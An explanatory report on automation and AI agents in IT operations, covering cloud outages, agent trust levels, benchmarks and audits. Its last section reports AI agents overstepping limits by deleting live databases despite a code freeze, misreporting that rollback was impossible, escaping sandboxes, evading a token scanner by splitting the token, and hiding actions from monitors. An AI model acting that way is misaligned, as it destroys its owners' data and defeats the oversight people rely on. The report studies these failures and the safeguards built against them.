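A second automated system then made Facebook unreachable from the internet. The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses. Facebook's DNS servers sit in many smaller facilities and announce to other networks how to reach them. If a server can't contact the data centres, it withdraws its announcement, so that when one facility has a fault, users are sent to a healthy one. On that day every facility lost contact with the data centres at the same time, so all the servers withdrew their announcements and other networks couldn't find them, even though the servers still worked.

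The outage lasted about six hours and took down Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Oculus. Engineers could not reach the data centres remotely because the normal network and its backup were both down, and many of their investigation tools depended on DNS. The company sent people to the data centres, where security measures made it hard to get in and to alter the routers. Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* added that staff were locked out of their offices and could not use the company's own login system.

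Restoring the connection was also dangerous. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Staff handled this well because the company had long run "storm" drills, in which it deliberately takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. These drills give engineers the kind of hands-on practice that Bainbridge recommended for plant operators. But the company had never rehearsed losing the whole backbone, and reaching the routers took far longer than bringing the services back safely.

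### Amazon, October 2025

DynamoDB is an Amazon database service that many of the company's other cloud services depend on. Customers connect to it through a DNS name for each region. Each name points to hundreds of load balancers, which share out requests among servers, and Amazon constantly adjusts how much traffic each load balancer receives.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes the two programs that manage DynamoDB's DNS records. The Planner writes a new plan whenever capacity or demand changes, and the Enactor carries it out by changing the records. Amazon runs three copies of the Enactor in separate zones so that updates continue if a zone fails. The copies all do the same work and use a lock to take turns.

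Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, later explained the failure in a talk that Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, transcribed. With the invented plan numbers from his slides, it went roughly like this:

1. The first Enactor picks up plan 110 and checks that it is newer than the plan in force. It makes this check only once.
2. It then fails to get the lock several times in a row, which is very unusual, and falls far behind.
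3. Meanwhile the Planner produces many more plans, and a second Enactor applies plan 145.
4. The first Enactor finally gets the lock and replaces plan 145 with plan 110, because the result of its old check still stands.
5. The second Enactor begins its routine clean-up, finds that plan 110 is very old, and deletes it, even though it is now the plan in force.

At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, DynamoDB's domain name in Northern Virginia stopped resolving to any IP address. The next plan should soon have repaired this. But each time an Enactor applied a plan, it also saved a pointer to the plan being replaced so that engineers could roll back, and if either step failed, neither took effect. The plan being replaced no longer existed, so every later update failed.

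Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) observed that Amazon had added each of the parts involved in the incident to make the system more reliable. The spare Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the rollback pointer were all sensible on their own.

The programs had authority to change or delete a service's address for a whole region without human approval. Engineers found the cause after 50 minutes and restored the records at 2:25 a.m. The responsible team had received hundreds of alarms and took 15 minutes to find the one that pointed to the problem. Each plan's identifier was a long random string that tired people found hard to compare. Amazon had practised for a failure to update DNS, but its recovery tools depended on a working Enactor, so many of them failed too.

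Most of the disruption came after the DynamoDB database was repaired. Amazon's rented servers run on physical machines that must renew a lease with a manager program every few minutes, and renewal depends on DynamoDB. When the database came back, so many leases had expired that the manager program could not renew them before the attempts timed out, and each failure added work to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this. They limited incoming requests and restarted the manager machines in stages, which cleared the problem by 5:28 a.m.

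Newly started servers then had to wait for their network settings. Automated health checks tested some of them before the settings arrived, so the system took working load balancers out of service, then returned them when the next check passed. The extra load triggered an automatic failover that removed more healthy capacity. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned this failover off, and connection errors stopped. Normal operation largely resumed by the afternoon. The damage was mostly in one region, but Redshift, a data warehouse service, relied on Northern Virginia to check some kinds of login, so for about an hour and a half customers anywhere in the world could not run queries with those logins.

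### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and protects them from attacks. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot. The model reads a file listing the request features it uses. A database query produced a new file every five minutes, and software quickly sent it to every machine on the network. Cloudflare (2025) explained that this speed was necessary because attackers change their tactics quickly.

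On 18 November an engineer's change to the database's permissions caused the query to return duplicate entries. The model normally used about 60 features, but the new file exceeded the traffic software's limit of 200. The software checked the limit, but when the file failed the check, it crashed instead of keeping the old file. Visitors to many websites got an error page. Machines running an older version of the software didn't crash, but they gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked suspected bots also blocked many real people.

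Cloudflare's automation could replace a file on every machine in its network within minutes, without first testing the new file on a few machines. The company called the resulting outage its worst since 2019 and the only one in over six years to stop most of its core traffic.

Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack because the network kept recovering and failing again. Only part of the database had the new permissions, so each five-minute cycle produced either a good file or a bad one. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, went down at the same time by coincidence, which made an attack seem more likely. About three hours after the first errors, engineers stopped the automatic updates, put an earlier file in place by hand and restarted the software.

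### What happened to the automation

| Automation | During the outage | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Google's maintenance software | Engineers halted it | Google would restart it only with safeguards against stopping programs in several locations at once |
| Facebook's command audit and DNS withdrawal | Both failed to contain the problem, and staff restored the network on site | The company promised more testing and drills, and announced no return to manual work |
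| Amazon's DNS Planner and Enactors | Engineers turned them off in every region | Amazon fixed the race and had them running everywhere by 28 October |
| Amazon's load-balancer failover | Engineers turned it off for four and a half hours | It returned that afternoon, and Amazon planned a cap on how much capacity one load balancer can remove |
| Cloudflare's bot file | Engineers stopped the updates | Cloudflare now releases such files gradually and falls back to the old version if a new one is unreadable |

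None of the companies announced that people would permanently take over the work. But their first reports appeared within days, when they had hardly had time to decide this, so later evidence matters more. In December 2021, two months after its outage, Meta (2021) said it needed its automated repair pipeline because of its scale. Howard reported in December 2025 that Amazon's DNS automation was operating normally again. Google's 2019 report doesn't give the date when its maintenance software returned.

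Companies could hardly do this work by hand. During the eight days when some or all of Amazon's DNS automation was off, the company could not necessarily add capacity to DynamoDB. Amazon could tolerate this because it plans capacity weeks or months ahead, but if the automation had been banned permanently, engineers would have had to update hundreds of thousands of records by hand.

People can also withdraw automation's authority more easily when a service can run longer without it. Amazon could freeze its DNS records safely, so engineers had time to find and test a fix. They still didn't finish disabling the system in every region until 5:38 a.m., nearly six hours after the failure. Until then, the same race condition could have occurred in other regions. Google's network lasted only minutes without its control plane. Google promised to extend that period and to have the control plane keep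 a saved copy of its settings, which would cut recovery time by a factor of ten.

Most of the new limits concern how far and how fast software can act. Cloudflare's *Code Orange*, published in May 2026, describes a system called Snapstone that releases a change to a small part of the network, watches for errors and automatically reverses the change if any appear. Cloudflare updates its free customers first and its most critical services last. It released changes to one of its systems this way more than 50 times in one week. The software still acts without approval, and it now has the authority to undo changes too. Google's *CAPA* describes similar limits on management operations, so that the network's availability doesn't depend on every engineer being careful.

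Amazon is also dividing DynamoDB into separate cells, each with its own DNS management, so that one bad update can't affect a whole region. It had started this work before the outage but had not yet extended it to DNS. Howard's team considered sending routine changes through a slow, careful process and keeping a fast one for emergencies, but recognized that a fast process nobody uses every day might not work when it's needed.

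Cloudflare responded more directly to people being locked out. Before November, only a handful of staff could use its emergency access, which gave them few tools. The company built backup ways into 18 key services, and in April 2026 it ran a drill with more than 200 people.

AI plays a small part in these changes. Howard's team used Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant, to search the logs after the outage. It picked out a failure at 6:49 UTC as the anomaly. The outage had begun at 6:48, so this was an effect and not the cause, but it still narrowed the search. Engineers also used Amazon Q to build a formal model, a mathematical description of every state the system can reach, and to compare that model with the software in use. They found that the original design was correct and that small later changes had introduced the race. A review when Amazon built the system would therefore have approved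 it, which illustrates the warning from Zhao and colleagues that a safe procedure can become unsafe as the system around it changes.

Cloudflare also uses AI to decide which code changes get an extra review by a person. Its AI code reviewers compare every proposed change with rules written by its engineers and flag possible violations for that review.

### Mistakes by people

It is better documented that companies automated more work after outages than that they handed work back to people, though handing it back would be expected if outages made them trust automation less. Cloudflare regarded manual changes to its customers' internet addresses as risky, so after the 2025 outages it set out to automate them, including the removal of address blocks that customers asked to stop using.

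*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) explains how the replacement failed. The new program regularly queried Cloudflare's address database for the blocks awaiting deletion. It left one field without a value, so the database treated the query as a request for every block belonging to customers of the service. The program then began to delete them all. Cloudflare's test data did not reveal the problem, and its tests had covered changes made by customers but not changes made by a program on its own.

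The program withdrew about 1,100 address blocks, a quarter of the total, before an engineer identified it and shut it down 50 minutes after it started. Some customers could restore their own service from Cloudflare's website. The program had also deleted other settings for about 300 blocks, and engineers did not finish restoring those until 23:03 UTC, about five hours after the start. An employee who misread the same request might have deleted the addresses of one or several customers, but would probably have noticed the mistake before deleting a thousand blocks.

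Cloudflare again chose to limit the automation. It planned a circuit breaker to stop changes that are too fast or too broad, and a way to return quickly to an earlier copy of the settings. It kept its goal of automating such tasks and finished the wider programme ten weeks after the failure.

Most of these cases involved both human and automated error, so they can't be used to compare the two cleanly. An engineer's permission change started Cloudflare's November outage, and automation spread it. At Facebook, automation failed to catch a bad command and then withdrew the company's addresses. A company can reasonably respond to either kind of mistake by adding an automated check, so we might not be able to tell which kind worries it more, even from a long list of outages.

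These outages are also a small sample, chosen because the operators explained them unusually well. AWS alone lists summaries of five service events in Northern Virginia between November 2020 and October 2025. The companies that publish these reports want to reassure customers and rarely mention internal decisions to let software do less. Still, Amazon and Cloudflare had strong reasons to withdraw authority from their software after some of their worst outages, and both kept the automation after limiting its reach. They wrote the software themselves, could inspect all of it and had engineers who could switch it off. An ordinary company that buys its automation from a vendor has fewer of these advantages, and may withdraw the software's write access after its first serious outage.

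## 2025 to 2026: what AI agents in IT operations are allowed to do

Unlike the programs behind those cloud outages, an AI agent chooses each step based on what it learned from the last one. This lets it work on faults that nobody wrote a rule for, but also makes it harder to list in advance everything it might do. Most operations agents that researchers have examined have much less authority than the programs that cut off DynamoDB.

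### From alert to checked repair

Microsoft's own cloud network is an exception, because agents there repair some faults without approval. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes four agents that divide the work.

The intake agent classifies the fault and looks up what the router connects to and whether it has failed before. It also decides whether the system may handle this kind of fault. If not, the incident goes to an engineer, with whatever the agent has found.

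The planning agent looks for the most likely cause and plans a repair using a library of playbooks, which Microsoft builds by recording how engineers fixed similar faults. Here it might plan to move traffic to neighbouring routers, restart the faulty one and bring the traffic back. The plan must include criteria for success and for giving up.

The execution agent reserves the router, saves a copy of its settings and carries out the plan, checking the result of each step. The verification agent then tests the router and watches it for a while in case the fault returns. If the tests fail, the system restores the saved settings.

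A language model can produce different plans from the same alert. Microsoft therefore has ordinary software check every plan against fixed rules before anything runs, and requires several separate runs of a model to produce the same answer on critical decisions. The second check is weaker because, as Zhao and colleagues warn, agents can share the same false assumption.

An agent's permissions depend on the action and the device. The software sorts actions into four classes: read-only, low-risk change, high-risk change and destructive. It limits each agent to certain sites or types of device, and caps how often it can act and how many devices it can affect at once. Before a repair, it also estimates the blast radius by working out which customers would lose service if the router being repaired never came back, whether the neighbouring routers can carry its traffic, and whether other work in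 progress would make things worse. Google's maintenance software lacked a working check on simultaneous work in June 2019. Any repair that exceeds the agent's limits goes to an engineer.

### Trust levels at Microsoft

Malik describes five levels of trust, which the system can assign separately to each category of incident.

| Level | What the agent does | Closest of the five steps |
|---|---|---|
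| 0, advisory | Suggests a repair, which an engineer carries out | Recommend |
| 1, supervised | Repairs once an engineer approves | Act after approval |
| 2, monitored | Repairs at once, and an engineer reviews the work later | Act, with review by exception |
| 3, autonomous | Repairs faults in approved categories with no human involvement | Between review by exception and acting alone |
| 4, self-improving | Also revises its own procedures | None |

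Level 4 weakens the earlier approval. Engineers approve a category because a particular procedure has worked, but at Level 4 the agent could change that procedure. Malik reports no separate results for this level.

To move up a level, an agent has to meet set thresholds for a minimum period on measures including its success rate, its speed, the share of its actions that were wrong or unnecessary, and how often engineers overrule it. Demotion is automatic. If too many repairs in one category fail within a set time, the agent drops to a lower level for that category, and if failures rise everywhere, the whole system can go back to only giving advice. This is a good design, since nobody has to notice the pattern and argue for a change. But it may be poor at catching needless repairs, because a router that was healthy before a restart will usually pass the tests afterwards.

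Malik reports that the agents resolve over 90% of well-understood faults without human help and make unnecessary repairs in under 5% of cases. He writes that none of these unnecessary repairs affected customers. In his companion paper, he reports that autonomous actions caused no incidents in the two most serious categories and that the average time to resolve an incident fell from 10.2 hours to 5 minutes.

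Malik does not give the number of repairs, but the network has about 3,000 incidents a day. If the agents made only 1,000 repairs a day, a rate just under 5% would mean up to 50 needless repairs a day, or about 18,000 a year. Restarting a healthy router does little harm as long as its neighbours can carry the traffic, so the claim that no customer noticed is believable, but it depends on the blast-radius check being right every time.

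Without the number of repairs, it is also impossible to say how reassuring the clean safety record is. If each repair has the same chance p of causing a serious outage, the chance of n repairs without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p exceeds roughly 3/n. A clean record is therefore compatible with a risk per repair as high as about 1 in 330 if there were 1,000 repairs, or about 1 in 33,000 if there were 100,000.

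The figures also lack a comparison group. The 10.2 hours is an average for common incidents before the project, while the 5 minutes covers only incidents that the agents finished by themselves, which were probably easier. Microsoft also standardised its rules and spent three months restructuring its monitoring data during the same period. A fairer comparison would probably shrink the gain of more than a hundredfold, but is unlikely to eliminate it. Malik reports no outside review of any of these figures.

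### What the audits found

Zhao and colleagues classified their 22 language-model systems by the highest level of authority each one used in a test, regardless of what its designers intended. Fourteen gave advice, and six chose their own queries but could not change anything. Two made changes without approval, within preset limits. None worked at the level in between, where the system acts only after a person approves.

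They also graded the evidence for each system by how demanding the test was.

| Grade | Kind of test | What it can establish | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | None, only a design | That the idea is coherent | Left out of the audit |
| E1 | Benchmark, often with faults that researchers caused | Which system scores better | STRATUS |
| E2 | Replay of real past incidents | Performance on realistic faults, with hindsight | Advice on over 40,000 Microsoft incidents |
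| E3 | Live deployment or a study with users | That people use the system | Nissist |
| E4 | Controlled comparison in a live service | Whether repairs work and what harm they do | Narya |

Nissist and STRATUS are the two systems that made changes. Nissist follows a company's troubleshooting guides, runs the steps its tools support and passes the rest to an engineer. In its evaluation, 20 on-call engineers used it on five incidents.

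STRATUS has several agents that only read data and one that makes repairs and can undo them. Its designers guarantee that a repair will not leave the service worse off, provided that nothing else changes the system while STRATUS is working, undoing a change restores the earlier state, and the risk of each attempt is limited. The first condition is hard to meet in a real outage, when several engineers and programs may be changing the same service. Microsoft's agents partly deal with this by reserving the device they are repairing.

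Narya, the only system the survey found with E4 evidence, predicts failures that would interrupt customers' virtual machines and picks from a small set of preventive actions. It is not a language model. A fifteen-month comparison in live use measured its results. Zhao and colleagues attribute the strength of the evidence to how little Narya is allowed to do. The survey's audit does not include Microsoft's network agents. Under its definitions, their evidence would rate E3, because Malik shows that the company uses them but does not show in a controlled test that they improve on engineers.

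A second review, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), reaches a similar conclusion. It found 13 operational systems in research published up to late August 2026. One was a read-only assistant, seven were investigators, and five could propose or make limited changes. The share with some power to make changes is higher than in the first review, partly because this one includes systems that only draft a change. No system had been tested on the whole sequence of proposing a change, having it independently checked, carrying it out, and rolling it back if needed. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that some companies describe their agents only in product documents or not at all. The research record therefore probably understates how much authority agents have in practice.

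Evidence from live services is also limited in cloud reliability research generally. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, mapped 1,794 studies. Of the 1,003 whose abstracts showed how the work was tested, 15.8% used production data or a live deployment. He classified the studies from their abstracts with the help of a language model, so the figure is rough.

As Zhao and colleagues explain, there is less evidence about agents with more authority because a company can measure an agent's mistakes in a live service only by letting it make them. Controlled comparisons are still possible. Trane's buildings alternated between AI and ordinary rules from day to day, and a cloud company could similarly assign incidents in one approved category at random to agents or engineers, then compare recovery times and side effects. With 3,000 incidents a day, Microsoft might need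 only a few weeks to compare recovery times, but measuring rare, serious failures would take much longer.

### Diagnosis and repair on benchmarks

Most benchmarks test whether an agent can find a fault. OpenRCA, published in 2025, tested agents on 335 failures with over 68 gigabytes of monitoring data, and the best agent solved 11.34% of the failures. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that score may not reflect what agents can do now.

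Its successor, OpenRCA 2.0, is more useful because it scores the reasoning as well as the answer. Zhao and colleagues report that agents named the correct service in 76.0% of its cases, traced a verified path from cause to symptom in 61.5%, and found the complete set of causes in only 20.7%. An engineer who gets the right service from an agent has a good place to start, even if the explanation is wrong. But an agent with permission to make repairs could restart that service and bring response times back to normal while leaving a second cause in place.

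ORCA-bench contains 1,079 on-call tasks on a live test system. Agents there invented causes in up to 40% of cases.

Fewer benchmarks test repair. AIOpsLab runs real applications, introduces faults and checks whether the agent's actions fix them. ITBench tests agents in live environments on tasks involving service faults, cloud spending and compliance. Zhao and colleagues describe its reported resolution rates as low. Natural faults may be harder to fix than those in benchmarks.

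Low benchmark scores and a 90% success rate at Microsoft can both be accurate. A benchmark usually gives an agent an unfamiliar system and a fault that could be almost anywhere, while Microsoft's agents get faults in categories that engineers have already approved, with a playbook for each. Written procedures also help in tests. Agents in one system, Flow-of-Action, followed standard operating procedures and located the fault 64.01% of the time, compared with 35.50% for agents that chose their own steps. Success rates also depend on which incidents an agent attempts, so Zhao and colleagues want developers to report how many cases were eligible and how many the agent attempted, neither of which Malik gives.

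### What Amazon and Microsoft sell

Amazon's DevOps Agent left public preview at the end of March 2026, and AWS advised customers to give it only the read-only permissions it needed for investigations. On 25 August, AWS gave the agent the ability to make changes.

Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, tested the new feature that week. It is off by default. To use it, a customer has to create a role that limits what the agent can ever do, then switch the feature on. The ready-made role allows almost everything except changes to accounts, identities and credentials. But a person has to approve each change, and the agent then receives temporary credentials that cover only that change. The agent is also limited to a list of permitted actions that AWS maintains.

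In Takayama's first test, a firewall rule that let an application reach its database was deleted. The agent found the problem and sensibly proposed restoring the rule, but it could not do so because that action was not on AWS's list. In a second test, a network route was missing. The agent asked permission to add it, and after Takayama pressed "Approve", it added the route and restored the application.

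The agent refuses some actions even with approval, including deleting servers or databases and changing the boundaries on its own permissions. Because it won't change those boundaries, it can't restore authority that its owners took away.

Azure SRE Agent, a Microsoft product for customers, can have more freedom than the network agents Malik describes. It can run any action available in Azure's command-line tool, according to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*. The customer chooses between "Review" mode, in which the agent proposes a change and waits for approval, and "Autonomous" mode, in which it makes the change and reports afterwards.

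Microsoft's *Run modes* lists Review as the default for the agent as a whole but Autonomous as the default for each new incident response plan and scheduled task, whose settings override the agent's. A customer who keeps the default on a production incident plan therefore gets Autonomous mode, although Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents. Even in Review mode, the agent needs approval only for changes to Azure infrastructure. It can send emails or post messages without approval unless the customer adds other controls.

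Permissions are a separate safeguard. An agent with only read access must ask an administrator to authorise each change, even in Autonomous mode, and Microsoft says the agent returns to its own permissions afterwards. The risk arises when an incident plan is on the default setting and the agent has standing write access.

Microsoft suggests starting with Review for two to four weeks, then switching to Autonomous for the kinds of repair that engineers consistently approve. That period provides little evidence about rare faults. If a fault occurs three times a week and engineers approve all 12 repairs in four weeks, the failure rate could still be as high as about 22%, by the same calculation as before. That may be acceptable for restarting a test server, but not for changing a production database. A better rule would require a set number of successes, with more for riskier actions, instead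 of a set number of weeks.

The agent can also investigate connected Amazon and Google cloud accounts. Microsoft starts Google connections with read access, but a company that widened the agent's permissions could have it making changes in Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's clouds.

Amazon introduced a successor, the AWS Ops Agent, at its 2026 re:Invent conference. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026) reported that the agent can review changes before they reach production and help investigate and resolve problems. Amazon also announced that it would give every agent, including those started by other agents, its own verifiable identity and credentials, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026). This should make it easier to trace a change to the agent that made it, and to withdraw that agent's access without shutting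 down the others.

### "No-human operations"

The consultancy Thoughtworks, which builds AI agents for operations work, calls its current approach "no-human operations", which it reached in about two years. In late 2024, AI suggested a response to every support ticket and a person handled it. By the third quarter of 2025, an agent answered low-risk requests first, and a person stepped in when the agent's confidence was low. From early 2026, agents planned fixes, tried them in an isolated test environment and closed the tickets.

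In September 2026, Thoughtworks decided to replace the language models that sorted its tickets with "decision models", which are cheaper and only classify. The system now sorts every request, then either fixes the problem or escalates it. People watch or help the system but no longer routinely intervene in individual tasks.

The name overstates the change, because a system that escalates still needs a person to escalate to. This is a form of review by exception that gives the software a lot of control over what people see. A ticket that the sorting model wrongly marks as routine may never reach a person. Thoughtworks names escalation and oversight as the main risk of the new arrangement. It had already worried that reviewers in 2025 might be approving the agents' answers without checking them.

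Thoughtworks does not report the number of tickets, the error rate or the share of cases escalated, and it sells the kind of service it describes. Its account is decent evidence that a technically skilled firm can work this way with its own support tickets, but much weaker evidence about a bank or a hospital with decades of old systems.

Network teams seem to be moving more slowly. LeMagIT's *AIOps pour le réseau* (2026) reported that AI agents still mostly advise network teams, who take a "trust but verify" approach, though autonomous systems are gaining ground as networks become more complex. MarketBeat reported that people also supervise Delta Air Lines' agents, in IT and elsewhere, and that Delta built a switch that can cut off an agent within seconds if its evaluation scores cross a threshold.

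Malik reports that even at Microsoft, where the AI's recommendations were 94% accurate while engineers still made the decisions, the move to acting without approval took another five months of demonstrations, safety analysis and gradual expansion. He advises companies to start with frequent, simple faults, where an agent can build a record quickly and a mistake does little harm. He also complains that companies treat a person's error as a lesson but an AI's error as a failure of the system, and that one visible failure can wipe out months of trust.

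## 2025 to 2026: failures of AI agents and the authority withdrawn after them

AI agents have now failed publicly often enough to test Malik's complaint that one visible failure can destroy trust built over months. Most of these agents were coding assistants, not operations products, but a coding assistant that can write to a live database has as much authority over it as an operations agent would, and often fewer checks.

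### Agents that deleted live data

Replit sells an AI agent that builds and runs software from plain-language requests. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin had been using it for nine days to build a web app, according to an interview quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change. SFist (2025) reported that he had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent still had write access to the live database and deleted all of it, including executives' contact details. When Lemkin asked, the agent told him a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data anyway.

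Tom's Hardware quoted the agent's explanation that it had "panicked instead of thinking". A language model generates such an explanation from the conversation, the same way this one had generated its wrong answer about the rollback, so the explanation is poor evidence of the cause. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, offered a refund and announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollback, and a planning mode in which the agent cannot change the code.

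In early 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, had chosen to delete and recreate a live system in December 2025, interrupting a service for 13 hours. According to The Stack, a senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention" and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon disputes this account. It said the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, and blamed misconfigured access controls, saying the engineer involved was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

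Both accounts could be true, because the permissions made the deletion possible and the agent may still have chosen it. The Decoder reported Amazon's argument that the same thing could happen with any developer tool. Any tool with the same permissions could delete a system, but an ordinary tool does so only when somebody tells it to. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for production access, though The Stack noted that Amazon had not specified whether this covered agents' access. Amazon called the newspaper's claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false".

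In April 2026 an agent in Cursor, an AI code editor, was doing a routine task for the startup PocketOS. Smith (2026) writes in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent came across an access key in company code it could read, used the key to reach the live database, and deleted the database and its backups. The details are uncertain because Smith describes an Amazon key, while Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a deleted storage volume at another hosting company, Railway.

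Backups were also inadequate in two later cases. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a developer's live database for the test one and destroyed it, and that backups restored only part of the data. In October a Swedish newspaper's sources blamed an agent for deleting a finished season of a reality show from a production company's server. According to Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*, the broadcaster blamed human factors and a failed backup but did not entirely rule out AI. The raw footage survived, but the premiere was delayed from November to 2027.

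To count such cases, the security company Cyera examined 7,246 public incident reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and found 344 that concerned companies, according to РИАМО's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*. It recorded damage in 137 cases, including 65 in which an agent deleted data. Almost always, the agent had access to a command line or code repository and did not ask anyone to confirm dangerous commands. Cyera sells tools for controlling AI's access to data, so it benefits from alarm about agents. Its count doesn't show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many did similar work without trouble.

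### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI developers have also had failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) explains why the company had paused internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods.

In one test, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the test's public instructions asked entrants to submit results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted its results to GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method and used it in theirs, so the disclosure could not be undone.

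In another task, the model tried to recover other systems' private answers. A scanner detected a login token in the model's command and blocked the command. The model then split the token in two, disguised the halves and rejoined them while the program ran. Earlier models had stopped at such barriers.

OpenAI concluded that it could not rely on checking actions one at a time, because each step can look acceptable when the whole sequence is not. It trained the model to retain its instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it until the user has reviewed it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One of those was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. The command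 failed only because it timed out, and an engineer running a live service might have considered it more serious.

OpenAI restored limited internal access and reported no serious evasion in the weeks that followed. But the day after publishing this account, it disclosed a much worse failure. During a cyber-security evaluation, its models had escaped a sandbox through an unknown software flaw and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the escaped models was a research prototype, which OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated, encrypted and restricted from research access.

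Forlini (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had also paused training for two weeks. The company now requires monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates its more capable models with tools, and it estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity, so an agent could keep running for half an hour after an alarm. Mallett (2026) reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that the PocketOS agent needed only nine seconds to delete the data.

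In September another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

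It also barred internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a pilot review described in the same report, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

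On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents during evaluations in an outside company's sandbox. Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but the sandbox had been left open to the internet. The earliest incident was in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman. The letter quotes Anthropic's finding that one model recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.

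Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside cyber-security evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By 31 August both sets of evaluations and most of the training had resumed. Some high-risk environments stayed off until staff could review them by hand, and others remained off pending a better classifier, a program that detects escape attempts. In internal evaluations, the classifier blocks the attempt before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

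Anthropic suspects that training is part of the cause. Its researchers trained a model on 80 environments in which it could cheat, and in simulations that model was willing to attack other companies' systems. None of Anthropic's released models behaved as badly. Anthropic later conceded that its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. A company that buys an agent is even less likely to spot such problems, because it can't inspect the training.

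### Which failures approval would have stopped

Some of these agents made mistakes while doing a job their owner had given them, with access the owner meant them to have. For example, in November 2026 the law professor William Baude asked Claude to update page numbers in old lecture notes, and returned from lunch to find that it had deleted the notes and his current syllabus. He recovered both from Dropbox. An approval step would probably have stopped this if it had shown him which files the action would affect. The developer whose agent mixed up two databases might have approved the command if the request had not named the database.

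Other agents went beyond their scope by doing something their owner had forbidden or by getting past a control. Lemkin already had an approval rule, but it existed only as an instruction to the agent. РИАМО quotes Sergei Zhitinsky, founder of Git in Sky, as saying that a ban that exists only in a conversation with a model does not technically restrict anything. He proposed that the agent prepare a plan, a person approve it, and a separate program carry it out. Similarly, Amazon's DevOps Agent receives credentials for a change only after a person approves it. Human approval may still fail to stop a model that looks for ways around the rule, because a person shown the two halves of OpenAI's disguised token separately might have approved both.

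In the remaining cases, the agent had access that no one knew about. Approval offers the least protection in these cases, because a reviewer who believes a sandbox is sealed has no reason to refuse a command inside it.

| Case | Kind of failure | Would enforced approval have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Beyond scope | Yes, very probably |
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | Mistake within scope, or unknown access on Amazon's account | Probably, if the reviewer saw that the plan deleted a live system |
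| PocketOS, April 2026 | Unknown access, then beyond scope | Only if the hosting company required it for every deletion |
| Claude Opus 5 and the wrong database, July 2026 | Mistake within scope | Probably, if the request named the database |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Beyond scope | Doubtful |
| Anthropic's evaluations, April to July 2026 | Unknown access | Probably not |

Cyera estimated that requiring human confirmation of irreversible actions would have prevented most of its 344 cases. That is plausible for deletions, which are easy to recognise, but reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms.

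### Whether the authority came back

In most of the documented cases, the owner restored the agents' authority within weeks, with tighter limits. The clearest exception is OpenAI's prototype, which the company had never planned to release.

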